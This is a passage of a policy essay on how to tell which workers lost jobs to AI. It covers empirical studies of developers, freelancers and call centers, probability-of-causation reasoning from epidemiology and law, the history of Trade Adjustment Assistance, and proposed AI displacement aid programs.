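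Offshoring could also explain some of the losses among young developers, whose jobs are much easier to move abroad than jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller. But young workers lost ground in exposed jobs of that second kind too, and offshoring is unlikely to explain those losses. Both US studies count only workers in the US, so their data would not show that a company had replaced ten developers in Seattle with ten in Bangalore.

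Remote work could also have hurt beginners even if no jobs moved abroad, since a junior developer learns less when her colleagues are at home. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with the payroll data and got a different result. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work.

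AI has probably reduced hiring of young developers. Most other explanations don't fully account for the decline, which is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimate ranges from 8 to 18 points depending on the adjustments, and it covers all exposed occupations, so it can't show what share of the missing developer jobs is due to AI.

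### Copywriters and other freelancers

The payroll and unemployment data are nearly useless for freelance copywriters, who aren't on an employer's payroll and usually can't claim ordinary unemployment benefits. Online job platforms are a better source because they record each job a client offers and what the freelancer earns.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou used such records in *The short-term effects of generative artificial intelligence on employment* (2024). Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The larger fall in earnings suggests that writers also earned about 3 percent less per job. Hui and colleagues found no sign that a strong record on the platform protected freelancers.

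In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted the jobs that clients advertised. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing, programming and similar work had fallen by 21 percent relative to work that was harder to automate, such as video services. This decline measures lost opportunities, and advertisements can fall much faster than the number of jobs existing freelancers complete, for instance if regular clients stay while new ones try a chatbot first. The two studies also cover different periods, so their figures of 2 and 21 percent don't estimate the same thing.

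AI's effect is easier to separate from other causes in the platform studies than in the research on employees. Clients can stop ordering within days, whereas an employer may take a year to change its hiring plans, so a sharp change soon after November 2022 is hard to attribute to interest rates or a tax rule. A general slump in online freelancing would have reduced the comparison jobs too.

But these early results date from when chatbots wrote much worse than they do now, and the effect on writers could have grown a great deal since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, also cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent. Some people who lost writing work may have found other work through the same platforms, though few copywriters can switch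 to machine learning.

Platforms also cover only part of the market. The writer whose client emailed that he couldn't ignore the profit margin may have met that client through a friend, and then no platform would have recorded the loss. There seem to be no good statistics on copywriters with direct clients. They may do better than copywriters on platforms because their clients know them, or worse because they have more well-paid work to lose.

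### Call-center workers

Customer service representatives are the second-largest occupation in the most AI-exposed fifth of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample, and Massenkoff and McCrory find that their main tasks increasingly appear in automated uses of Claude. US payroll data show a decline in employment among the youngest representatives, but a count of US jobs looks the same whether an American agent loses her job to a voicebot or to an agent in Manila.

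Offshoring doesn't affect a worldwide count of call-center jobs, since a job that moves from Ohio to the Philippines doesn't change the total. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call-center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Offshoring alone therefore can't explain the decline, which began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

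Causes other than AI could explain Revelio's figure. Customers have been moving from phone calls to apps and websites for years, and a bank that lets people replace a lost card online needs fewer agents even if it uses no AI. The figure also tracks change over time without comparing it to a group of similar workers whom AI didn't affect. And firms like Revelio rely heavily on online professional profiles, which call-center agents may maintain less carefully than developers do. The figure is good evidence that the call-center industry has stopped growing, but only suggestive evidence that AI is the reason.

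The Philippines, one of the world's main call-center locations, has so far not followed the global decline in call-center jobs. Its industry association says that contact centers and other outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). The association has an interest in sounding confident, and its total includes people who do bookkeeping or process insurance claims. But if the number is roughly right and call centers got a fair share of the growth, the decline elsewhere must have been steeper than the global average. Some of the jobs that rich countries lost may then have moved to the Philippines rather than been replaced by software, which is a reason for caution in attributing any one American agent's job loss to AI.

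A fall of 5.3 percent in almost three years can happen with few layoffs. If a third of a call center's agents resign every year, as is plausible in a stressful job with low pay, the company can shrink by 5 percent within a few months by not replacing them. Applicants who never hear back then lose out. Revelio's total doesn't reveal how much of the decline happened this way, so it could mean that workers lost their jobs, that applicants weren't hired, or both.

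In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the call-center workers who left went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Some would have taken a pay cut even without AI, for example to avoid night shifts. The others may have lost pay because of AI even though they found new work quickly, and they would hardly show up in unemployment claims or layoff counts.

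## From a group's risk to one person's case

Even if economists knew exactly how many jobs an occupation had lost to AI, they might have no idea whether a particular worker had lost hers for that reason. People in every occupation lose jobs every year because clients leave, sites close or managers hired too many people. AI adds to these losses, and a count of the additional losses doesn't identify which workers lost their jobs because of AI.

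In a hypothetical group of 1,000 call-center agents whose employers have adopted AI, 120 lose their jobs in one year, and 100 would have lost them even without AI. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, would describe this with the relative risk (RR). The RR here is the rate of job loss with AI divided by the rate without it, so 12 percent divided by 10 percent, or 1.2.

AI has therefore increased job losses by a fifth, a serious effect for the occupation. But it accounts for only 20 of the 120 losses. If an assessor picks one of the 120 agents at random, the chance that she would have kept her job without AI is one in six. This is the probability of causation, and it follows from the relative risk alone:

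(rate with AI − rate without AI) ÷ rate with AI = 1 − 1/RR

With an RR of 1.2, the result is 1 − 1/1.2, or one-sixth.

The figure describes how much the assessor knows, since AI either made the difference to this agent or it didn't. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written for judges, that some statisticians refuse to give a probability for a single case. If 60 percent of the balls in a box are blue and someone hides one behind a screen, these statisticians would say only that the ball is blue or it isn't.

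The US payroll estimates can't simply replace the invented numbers, because they mostly reflect reduced hiring.

### The doubling rule in US courts

In most civil lawsuits, the person suing has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The formula gives a probability above one-half only if RR is above 2. In the call-center group, that would require more than 200 agents to lose their jobs, instead of 120.

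Some US courts have used this threshold in cases about drugs and toxic substances. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Kozinski, 1995), a federal appeals court applied it to the case of two children born with limb defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. About one in 1,000 babies has such a defect even when the mother has not taken the drug, so the families had to show a rate of more than two in 1,000 among babies whose mothers had. None of their statistical experts claimed that the drug more than doubled the risk, and the court ruled for the manufacturer.

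Kozinski conceded in a footnote that the rule would produce unjust results. With an RR of 1.2, none of the 120 agents could win, not even the 20 whom AI displaced. If the RR were 2.1, all 210 agents who lost their jobs could win, including 100 who would have lost them anyway.

One alternative is to pay everyone in proportion to the probability that AI caused their job loss. If the full award were $12,000, the same as a year of AI Dividend stipends, each of the 120 agents would get $2,000. The total of $240,000 would be right, but the 20 people who lost their jobs to AI would get far too little, and the other 100 would get money for a loss that AI didn't cause. According to Green and colleagues, Judge Richard Posner was a leading advocate of this approach, but courts had not adopted it in toxic-substance cases by 2011.

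Some courts require an RR above 2, while others treat the number as one piece of evidence among several. A new edition of the judges' manual that contains the chapter came out on December 31, 2025, according to the law firm Dechert. Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* found that the new epidemiology chapter repeats much of the old one.

Compensation schemes use the same calculation outside the courts. Since 2005, South Korea has calculated probabilities of causation for workers who developed cancer after exposure to radiation (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018, *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*). Such a scheme can draw on decades of research relating radiation doses to cancer, but there is no comparable measure of an individual worker's exposure to AI.

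### A fair comparison, and jobs that AI saved

The one-in-six figure depends on two assumptions. One is that the comparison is fair, meaning that 100 agents would have lost their jobs without AI. Researchers can only estimate that number, and a small error can change the probability a lot. If the employers had hired too many people in the pandemic and would have dismissed 110 agents anyway, AI caused only ten of the 120 losses, and the probability falls by half, to one in 12. *A Matching Based Theoretical Framework for Estimating Probability of Causation* (2018) also found the formula very unstable when the data change slightly.

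The other assumption is that AI didn't save anyone's job, though it might have. A voicebot could let a call center cut its prices and keep a client that would otherwise have left, so the agents who serve that client would keep their jobs.

Suppose AI saved the jobs of 30 of the 100 agents who would have lost them without it. The other 70 still lost theirs, so AI must have caused 50 of the 120 job losses. The probability of causation is then 50 out of 120, or 42 percent. The relative risk is still 1.2, because it reflects only the net increase of 20.

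*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives limits on the probability that AI caused a worker's job loss when the comparison is fair but AI may have saved some jobs. The lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, or zero if AI reduced losses overall. The upper limit is the rate of job loss with AI or the rate of keeping a job without it, whichever is smaller, divided by the rate of job loss with AI. Here the two rates are 12 and 90 percent, so the upper limit is 12 divided by 12, or 1. The probability could therefore be anywhere from one in six, the lower limit, to certainty.

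The probability would reach certainty only if AI saved the jobs of all 100 agents who would otherwise have lost them and displaced 120 different agents. That is far-fetched, but a probability somewhat above one in six is quite plausible, since AI can help one call center take business from another.

If the comparison is fair, an RR above 2 guarantees a probability of causation above one-half, but the probability can also be above one-half when the RR is below 2. Kozinski therefore went too far in writing that a lower figure "tends to disprove legal causation". It may leave the person suing without enough proof to win, but it doesn't show that the defendant didn't cause the harm.

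Better data can narrow the range, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who take the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who don't. The usual formula gives a probability of causation of 12.5 percent. But among 2,000 patients who choose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug die, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who don't.

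The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. Since 28 patients who avoided the drug did die, they account for all the deaths expected without it. The two users who died would therefore have lived without the drug, and the probability of causation is 100 percent. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers to make the point. To make the same calculation for AI, researchers would need a trial that gave AI to some employers at random, plus records from employers that decided for themselves whether to use it.

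### Layoffs that AI brings forward

The formula also counts only people who would still have had their jobs at the end of the period. Greenland and Robins (1988) object in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* that this is often not what people mean when they ask whether an exposure caused someone's illness. An exposure can also harm people by making something happen sooner.

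In their example, 24 people develop leukemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation, when only 18 cases would have occurred without it. The radiation may have caused six new cases and had no effect on the other 18, in which case it harmed a quarter of the patients. Or it may have made every case occur five years earlier, moving six later cases into the 20-year period, in which case it harmed all 24. The totals are the same either way, so a larger study would not show which happened.

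The call-center figures are just as ambiguous. AI may have displaced 20 of the 120 agents without affecting the others. Or the employers may have used it to carry out every planned layoff about ten weeks early, which moved 20 layoffs from early next year into this year. In that case, AI affected all 120 agents, but each lost only about ten weeks of pay. Even with proportional payment, an assessor would still have to decide whether AI harmed one-sixth of the agents or all of them.

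In *Relation of Probability of Causation to Relative Risk and Doubling Dose* (1999), Greenland called the unqualified use of the formula one of the most common errors experts make, and wrote that it had entered court precedents and legislation. But if the comparison is fair and AI saved no jobs, the formula does give a more limited result, the chance that a randomly chosen agent would still have been employed on a given date. An assessor who uses it should therefore state which date they chose. An agent whose job would have ended ten weeks later counts as displaced if the date is a month away, but not if it is a year away.

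The length of the loss may be more useful than the probability when setting the size of a payment. Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the average number of healthy years that people lose because of an exposure. The equivalent for AI would be the average number of weeks of pay lost. Researchers could estimate this for the whole group with a good comparison, but they would need much stronger assumptions to divide it among individuals.

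### How personal evidence changes the odds

If an assessor knows only that an agent belongs to the group and lost her job, one in six is the right starting point. Usually the assessor knows more. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 agents answered billing questions, the task that the voicebots took over. For simplicity, assume again that AI saved nobody's job.

| Agents | Number | Jobs lost without AI | Jobs lost with AI | RR | Probability of causation |
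|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 100 | 10 | 30 | 3 | two in three |
| All others | 900 | 90 | 90 | 1 | zero |
| Whole group | 1,000 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | one in six |

The group's relative risk of 1.2 is an average that doesn't apply to anyone in it, because AI tripled the risk for billing agents and had no effect on the rest.

An assessor can get the same answer by updating the odds. Before the assessor learns what work the agent did, the odds that AI displaced her are 20 to 100, or 1 to 5. All 20 of the agents whom AI displaced worked on billing, but only ten of the other 100 did, so billing work is ten times as common among the displaced agents as among the others. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 10 to 5, or 2 to 1, a probability of two in three.

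Ruling out other causes helps in the same way. Suppose 60 of the 100 losses that would have happened anyway came from the closure of one site, where AI displaced nobody. If an agent worked elsewhere and the assessor doesn't know their duties, 40 other losses remain alongside the 20 due to AI, so the probability that AI caused the agent's loss rises from one in six to one in three. Green and colleagues describe courts that have accepted an RR below 2 on this reasoning. If genetics accounts for half the usual cases of a disease and a patient doesn't have the relevant genes, an RR above 1.5 may be enough. They caution that the method works only if a substantial share of the competing causes is known. Layoffs should be easier to investigate than most birth defects, if the employer cooperates.

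The factor of ten for the invented group comes from the table, but nobody has a list of which real layoffs AI caused. Researchers could make an imperfect estimate of such a factor by comparing layoffs by task at employers that did and didn't install a voicebot. For other kinds of evidence, an assessor would have to rely largely on judgment.

If managers say that AI is replacing the agent in 60 percent of the layoffs that AI causes and 6 percent of the others, the statement multiplies the odds that AI caused the layoff by ten. If AI washing is common and they say it in 30 percent of the others, the statement only doubles the odds. Starting from odds of 1 to 5, the probability that AI caused the layoff would be 67 percent in the first case and 29 percent in the second. An assessor who could say only that the factor was between three and 30 would get a probability anywhere from 38 to 86 percent.

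It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If a manager's statement and a dismissal letter both repeat the same company announcement, the letter adds almost nothing. Multiplying the odds by ten for each document would then overstate them at 20 to 1.

Sometimes an applicant doesn't know whether her employer used AI. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) corrects for this by multiplying the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure happened at all, given that the person suffered the loss. For example, if there is an even chance that the employer of a billing agent who lost her job used a voicebot, and a two-in-three chance that the voicebot displaced her if it did, the probability that a voicebot displaced her is one in three.

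Occasionally the evidence about one person is so direct that the group's risk hardly matters. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, gives the example of a bullet in a dead person that matches a particular gun, though even then an autopsy has to rule out a heart attack just before the shot. A client's email explaining a switch to a chatbot is closer to such direct evidence than most evidence about job loss.

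### Jobs that nobody was hired for

Personal evidence is much less helpful to people who were never hired. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply for junior programming jobs. Employers fill 80 openings, choosing at random, instead of the 100 they would have filled without AI. Of the 920 people they reject, 20, or about 2 percent, would have got a job without AI. No record shows which 20, because the employers never had to choose them.

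In each invented group, 20 people would have a job if not for AI. They are among 120 dismissed agents in one group and 920 rejected applicants in the other. A proportional payment based on a full award of $12,000 would be $2,000 for each dismissed agent and about $260 for each rejected applicant.

The doubling rule could never help these applicants. Employers would have rejected 900 of them without AI, so an RR above 2 would require more than 1,800 rejections, but only 1,000 people applied. Even if AI had eliminated every opening, only one in ten of the rejected applicants would have missed out on a job because of AI.

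It makes little difference if AI also helped some people get hired. Suppose employers used it to screen applicants, and all 80 people they hired were people they would otherwise have turned down. The 920 they rejected would then include all 100 people they would have hired without AI. Those 100 are still only 11 percent of the people rejected, and that is the upper limit under Tian and Pearl's formula.

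Strong personal evidence may not be enough either. The odds for a rejected applicant start at 20 to 900, or 1 to 45, so evidence that multiplies them by ten raises the probability only to 18 percent. If an employer had narrowed the search to four equally strong candidates and then withdrawn the vacancy because of AI, each would have a one-in-four chance of having lost that job, but Dean Grey never got past the first round in his search.

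A long search can, in principle, provide stronger evidence. Suppose each application has a 10 percent chance of success without AI and an 8 percent chance with it, and that each employer decides independently. After 40 applications, about 148 of every 10,000 people would have no offer without AI, and about 356 would have none with it. If someone had no offer after 40 applications with AI, the chance that AI made the difference would be 58 percent, although nobody could identify the job he missed.

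But employers don't decide independently in this sense, since they all see the same résumé. Someone with 40 rejections is more likely than the average applicant to have a weakness that would put off most employers with or without AI. To separate that from the effect of AI, an assessor would need to know how often people with similar résumés found work before employers adopted AI, and whether anything else in the job market had changed since.

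## Aid programs that test the cause of job loss, and programs that do not

The US government's Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) program offered money and training to people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, much as the AI Dividend tries to help people who have lost work to AI. TAA turned away people who had lost their jobs for other reasons. President John F. Kennedy, who proposed the program, argued that people injured by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt" (Leibenluft, 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). Congress created TAA in 1962 and let it lapse in 2022.

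Officials decided whether imports had caused job losses among a group of workers at one workplace, and then admitted almost anyone who had lost a job there in the qualifying period. They never calculated the chance that a particular worker had lost her job because of imports.

### How a petition worked

In the program's later decades, a case began with a petition to the Labor Department. A few workers from the same workplace, their union, their employer or a state employment office could file it. The petitioners named the employer and the site, described what the workers produced, and explained why they thought foreign competition was responsible, but they didn't have to prove it.

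An investigator at the Department then gathered evidence. The employer had to report, in confidence, its recent employment, sales and production, along with anything it had begun to import or make abroad. If those figures didn't settle the matter, the investigator wrote to customers that had cut their orders and asked what they were buying instead. Suppose a shoe factory had lost a third of its orders from a department store. The workers had a good case if the store replied that it now bought its shoes from Vietnam, but not if it replied that it had closed half its branches. The Department could subpoena companies that refused to answer.

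For an ordinary import case, the Department had to find that a significant number of workers had lost their jobs or were about to, that the firm's sales or production had fallen, and that rising imports of competing products had contributed enough to both. Congress later made more workers eligible. From the 1990s the program covered workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada, and from 2002 those who made components for products hit by imports. Service workers first became eligible in 2009.

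A certification covered a workplace, normally from one year before the petition to two years after the decision. Each worker then applied to her state's employment agency, which checked that she had lost her job for lack of work during that period, had worked for the firm long enough and had qualified for unemployment insurance. To receive weekly payments, she usually also had to enroll in training or get a waiver. No one at any stage asked whether she herself would have kept her job if imports hadn't risen.

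### From "the major cause" to "contributed importantly"

Congress's first test, in the 1962 law, was very strict. Workers had to show that imports were the major cause of their job loss and that trade agreements had caused the rise in imports. Workers at a factory that had lost money to foreign rivals for years could still fail the test, because the factory's machines were old or because the imports would have come without any agreement.

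The federal tariff commission, which judged the cases, approved none of the 26 applications filed in at least the first six years of the program. The first approvals came in November 1969. Leibenluft attributes the failure to the wording of the law, the commission's even stricter reading of it, and neglect by the White House. The stricter reading must have mattered a good deal, since the commission later approved petitions under the same law.

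The Trade Act of 1974 relaxed the test. Imports now only had to have "contributed importantly" to the job losses, and the act defined that phrase as "a cause which is important but not necessarily more important than any other cause". The act also dropped the requirement of a link to trade agreements. The government certified 1.3 million workers for aid between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980.

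The new wording doesn't explain all of that increase. The same act also raised benefits, which gave more people a reason to apply, and required a decision within 60 days. Administrators still had a lot of discretion. They approved 81 percent of claims in 1980 but fewer than 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, after Ronald Reagan's administration took a harder line. Import competition is unlikely to have become so much rarer within a year, though some of the later claims may have been weaker.

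In the earlier call center example, a lost client accounted for 30 of the 50 job losses and a voicebot for 20. If aid for AI job loss used a test like the 1962 one, nobody would get help, because the voicebot wasn't the major cause. Under a test like the 1974 one, the voicebot would count as an important cause, and the government could certify all 50 agents, including Dana, who would have kept her job without the voicebot, and Luis, who would have lost his anyway.

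So TAA paid some people whom imports had not harmed, even when officials applied the rules perfectly. But the government did not have to investigate Dana and Luis separately. To do that, it would have needed the list of agents by seniority and an explanation of how the company used that list.

### Why similar petitions got different answers

The evidence in a TAA case was better than most workers displaced by AI could expect to have, but investigators still disagreed about it. In a 2018 study, the economist Benjamin Hyman found that some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry. The outcome for some groups of workers must therefore have depended on which investigator handled their petition.

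Hyman used this inconsistency to measure the value of the aid by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. Workers who got TAA retraining gave up about $10,000 in income while they studied but earned about $50,000 more over ten years, according to Leibenluft. This method measures the effect on borderline cases, because any investigator would decide a clear case the same way. Workers with a doubtful claim to have lost their jobs to trade therefore apparently benefited a great deal from the aid.

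In 2012, however, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers who hadn't taken part, and estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. It followed them for only four years, during the Great Recession, and the two groups may have differed in ways it couldn't measure. Hyman's comparison is less vulnerable to such differences. If his estimate is roughly right, a wrongly rejected worker lost far more than the weekly checks.

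Many more workers never had their cases investigated. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Workers who got help often waited months or years after their layoff, despite the deadline for decisions.

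TAA has accepted no new groups since it lapsed and now serves only people approved earlier. The second Trump administration has proposed ending it altogether.

### What could take the place of import records

An investigator in a trade case could start with records kept for other purposes. Customs officials record the type, value and origin of imported goods, partly so that the government can tax them. A department store's purchase ledger shows how many pairs of shoes it bought from Maine and from Vietnam, and how much it paid for them. When a company starts using AI, no goods pass through customs, and often nobody outside the company records the change.

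The company itself has plenty of evidence. A voicebot's logs show how many calls it completed and how many it passed to a person. The supplier's invoices show when the company began paying and how much it used. Before buying, a manager may also have written a business case proposing to save 20 salaries. That would be the most useful document because it states the plan in advance. An investigator with TAA's powers could demand all these records, but a charity like the AI Dividend's organizers can only ask for them.

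Call centers are probably the easiest case, since agents and voicebots both handle calls, which can be counted. If a company's agents took 100,000 calls a month before the voicebot and 60,000 after it, while the voicebot took 40,000, the work has clearly moved from the agents to the voicebot. Software development has no comparable unit to count. A coding assistant may write half of the lines in a program, but a developer who used to write those lines now spends the time checking them. A general chatbot subscription is even less informative, because an invoice for 500 accounts doesn't show what staff used them for.

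Congress would also have to drop one of the three findings, that the firm's sales or production fell. A firm that loses its market to imports sells less, but one that automates its call center may sell as much as ever, or more, with fewer people, so its former agents would fail that test. The route for plants that moved to Mexico is a better model because it depended on whether the employer had shifted the work elsewhere, and an employer that automates shifts the work to software.

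TAA's questions to customers, however, would work well for job losses caused by AI. New York's checkbox misses call center agents who lose their jobs because a client, such as a bank, ends its contract after buying its own voicebot. TAA investigators routinely dealt with lost contracts and would have asked the bank what it was using instead.

The system was designed for goods, and the Labor Department at first rejected some programmers whose jobs had gone abroad. It reasoned that software sent electronically was not an "article" that anyone could import. The department changed this policy in 2006.

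Lawmakers have proposed ways to collect more data. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a Senate bill, would have the Labor Department ask the public how to design new survey questions and statements in WARN notices. *The Great American AI Act*, a draft House bill, provides for AI questions in federal surveys, disclosures in WARN notices and voluntary reporting of AI use by companies. Surveys and voluntary reports would help economists most, and an employer that expects a dispute with former staff is unlikely to volunteer evidence against itself.

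Two of the proposals below would tax AI use to pay for aid, and collecting the tax would require measuring that use. This could produce something close to a customs record, showing how much AI each company bought and when, but it would not show whose work the AI did.

### How new proposals decide who was displaced by AI

Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make aid depend on why workers lost their jobs, as TAA did. In *Resilient by Design* (2025), the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would extend unemployment benefits and add retraining and wage insurance for "workers displaced by AI". Somebody would have to decide which workers AI had displaced, and would face the same difficulties as TAA's investigators.

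Marinescu pairs this with a "Digital Dividend", a small cash payment to everyone, financed by a tax on the digital sector. The insurance is meant for a future in which AI causes only short spells of unemployment. If jobs became permanently scarce, the dividend could grow, and there would be less need to establish why each person lost their job. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, separating the people it displaced from other unemployed people would be very difficult, but a payment to everyone would make that unnecessary.

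Senator Ron Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) also combines aid that depends on the cause of job loss with aid that doesn't. Its Transition Wages would support people during retraining if technological change had displaced them, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). "Technological change" is broader than AI, so an agency wouldn't have to decide whether call-routing software counted as AI, but it would still have to determine whether a job was lost because of technology or because of lost clients or falling sales.

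Most of Wyden's bill does not test the cause of job loss. It would set a national minimum of 26 weeks for ordinary unemployment benefits and create a "jobseeker's allowance" for people outside that system, such as gig workers. A worker refused Transition Wages could still get the basic benefit, so a mistake about cause would be less serious than it was under the early TAA program. Wyden introduced the bill in October with three other Democrats, and it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Senate without Republican support.

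Senator Mark Kelly has moved further from TAA. His 2025 roadmap, *AI for America*, said TAA "too often failed workers" and lacked money, and called for an "AI economic adjustment program" with more generous unemployment insurance. His Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of previous wages for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). In 1962, TAA and unemployment insurance together could pay 75 percent of wages for twice as long. Kelly's increase appears to apply regardless of why a worker lost their job, so a warehouse worker whose site closed would get it too.

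Kelly's bill ties its funding to AI, with three new taxes on large technology companies' digital advertising, on AI use and on AI firms' "excess profits". The civil rights leader Al Sharpton, quoted in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), praised the bill because it recognizes an obligation to "the workers that technology displaces". He then described its safety net as one for people who lose work "through no fault of their own". This second group is different and much easier to identify, because a state agency already has to find out whether a claimant quit or committed misconduct, and the employer can usually answer in one line.

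This separation matters for the AI Dividend, whose organizers ask AI companies for money on the grounds that their products put people out of work. A legislature can tax the companies on those grounds without examining individual recipients. Two charities that depend on voluntary gifts have less freedom, because a company can refuse to give until it approves of the rules.

Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has spent decades on a different approach. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) proposed wage insurance against structural shifts "of whatever form". Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. An official can calculate it from two pay slips, without working out how much AI and offshoring each contributed to the layoff. Litan's newer plan, *A detailed, affordable plan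 for transition insurance in the AI era*, is aimed at disruption caused by AI. If it is as broad as the 2005 proposal, claimants would not have to prove that AI caused their layoffs.

TAA had its own wage insurance for workers over 50. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percent more likely to have a job during the two years after their layoff, and earned $18,000 more over four years, as Leibenluft reports. The program paid for itself, because people who found work sooner claimed fewer benefits and paid more tax. Everyone in the study had passed TAA's test of cause, so it doesn't show that the results would be the same for everyone who loses a job. Wage insurance also pays nothing to people who can't find work.

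The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, borrows the term "dislocated worker" from existing job-training law. The term broadly means someone who has lost a job and is unlikely to return to the same industry or occupation. An official judges whether a call-center agent can find another call-center job. That is easier to judge than why she lost the last one, and it may be a better guide to whether she needs retraining. The bill also counts students as workers, which could help people who never got a first job.

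| Proposal | Who would qualify | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marinescu's AI Adjustment Insurance | "Workers displaced by AI" | A condition for each person |
| Wyden's Transition Wages | People displaced by technological change | One qualifying cause among other technologies |
| Kelly's unemployment benefits | Unemployed people under ordinary rules | Source of the money |
| Brainard, Warren and Litan's wage insurance | People displaced by structural shifts of any kind | No separate role |
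| Bores's AI dividend | Americans in general | A condition for the country as a whole |
| Marinescu's Digital Dividend | Everyone | Source of some of the money |

### Presuming the cause from the occupation

A program could also keep the cause of job loss as a condition but assume that it is met. Leibenluft suggests that the government list occupations or industries at high risk from AI and automatically qualify anyone who loses a job in one of them. If customer service representatives were on the list, Dana and Luis would each need only proof of occupation and a dismissal letter, and they could have the money within weeks.

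The law on black lung disease is a precedent for presuming the cause. If a coal miner has the disease and spent at least ten years in the mines, the law presumes that the mines caused it, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. But coal dust causes nearly all cases of that disease, whereas call-center agents lose their jobs for many reasons. In the earlier example, where AI caused 20 of 120 job losses, a program that presumed AI was the cause would pay all 120 agents.

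It would also leave people out. A marketing manager whose employer cut her job to pay for data centers lost it because of AI, but marketing managers might not be on the list. There is also no agreed list to adopt, because the common measures of exposure disagree about many jobs. The call-center agent whose tasks scored 0.5 is barely above the cut-off of 0.49 that the California study used. If the raters had decided that software couldn't help with just one of her tasks, changing a customer's plan, her score would be 0.4 and she would lose the automatic right to aid.

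Any list would also need frequent updates. A new AI system can change what is possible in an occupation within months, but an agency might take a year to add that occupation to the list. Removing an occupation could be harder, because everyone in it would have a reason to object.

For those reasons, a presumption makes more sense for retraining than for cash. If programming jobs are disappearing, a programmer who lost her job because of a merger will face the same difficult search as one whose employer automated her work. Both may need a new occupation, and if they do, it doesn't matter much that the presumption is wrong about one of them.

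### Waiting until the whole economy changes

Alex Bores proposed his plan while running for the US House as a Democrat in New York. The government would pay Americans directly, but only "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to the memo Axios obtained. He compares the plan to fire insurance. A tax on AI use, public shares in leading AI companies and changes to the tax code would fund the payments.

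This removes the burden of proof from individuals. A copywriter wouldn't have to explain why her clients left, and Dean Grey wouldn't have to show which job he missed. But the government would have to answer the same causal question about the whole country, and economists already struggle to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates and pandemic over-hiring. The government would also have to define "meaningfully" with a number, which politicians who didn't want to pay could dispute for a long time.

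A trigger based only on the unemployment rate would be quicker to check than one based on the cause of job loss. Wyden's bill has such a trigger. It would provide benefits for up to 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent, whether the cause is an ordinary recession or a collapse in office work.

However, an economy-wide trigger would miss losses of the size that employers have announced so far. Even if AI caused every job cut that employers attributed to it in 2026, and none of those people found other work, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They would be in serious trouble long before any such trigger took effect. This kind of trigger is useful for deciding when to start a very large program, but it would do little to help the first few hundred thousand people who lose their jobs.

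### Wrongly refused and wrongly paid

Every test of cause excludes some people who lost their jobs to AI and accepts some who lost them for other reasons. Suppose 10,000 people in a state lose their jobs in a year, 1,000 of them because of AI. If the state requires individual proof, 200 of the 1,000 provide it and 800 are missed, while 50 other people are accepted by mistake. If the state instead accepts everyone who worked in a listed occupation, it covers 2,500 people, including 700 of the 1,000. It then misses 300 and accepts 1,800 by mistake. These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold for most realistic ones.

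| Rule | People paid | Displaced by AI but refused | Paid for another kind of loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual proof | 250 | 800 | 50 | $1.5 million |
| Presumption by occupation | 2,500 | 300 | 1,800 | $15 million |
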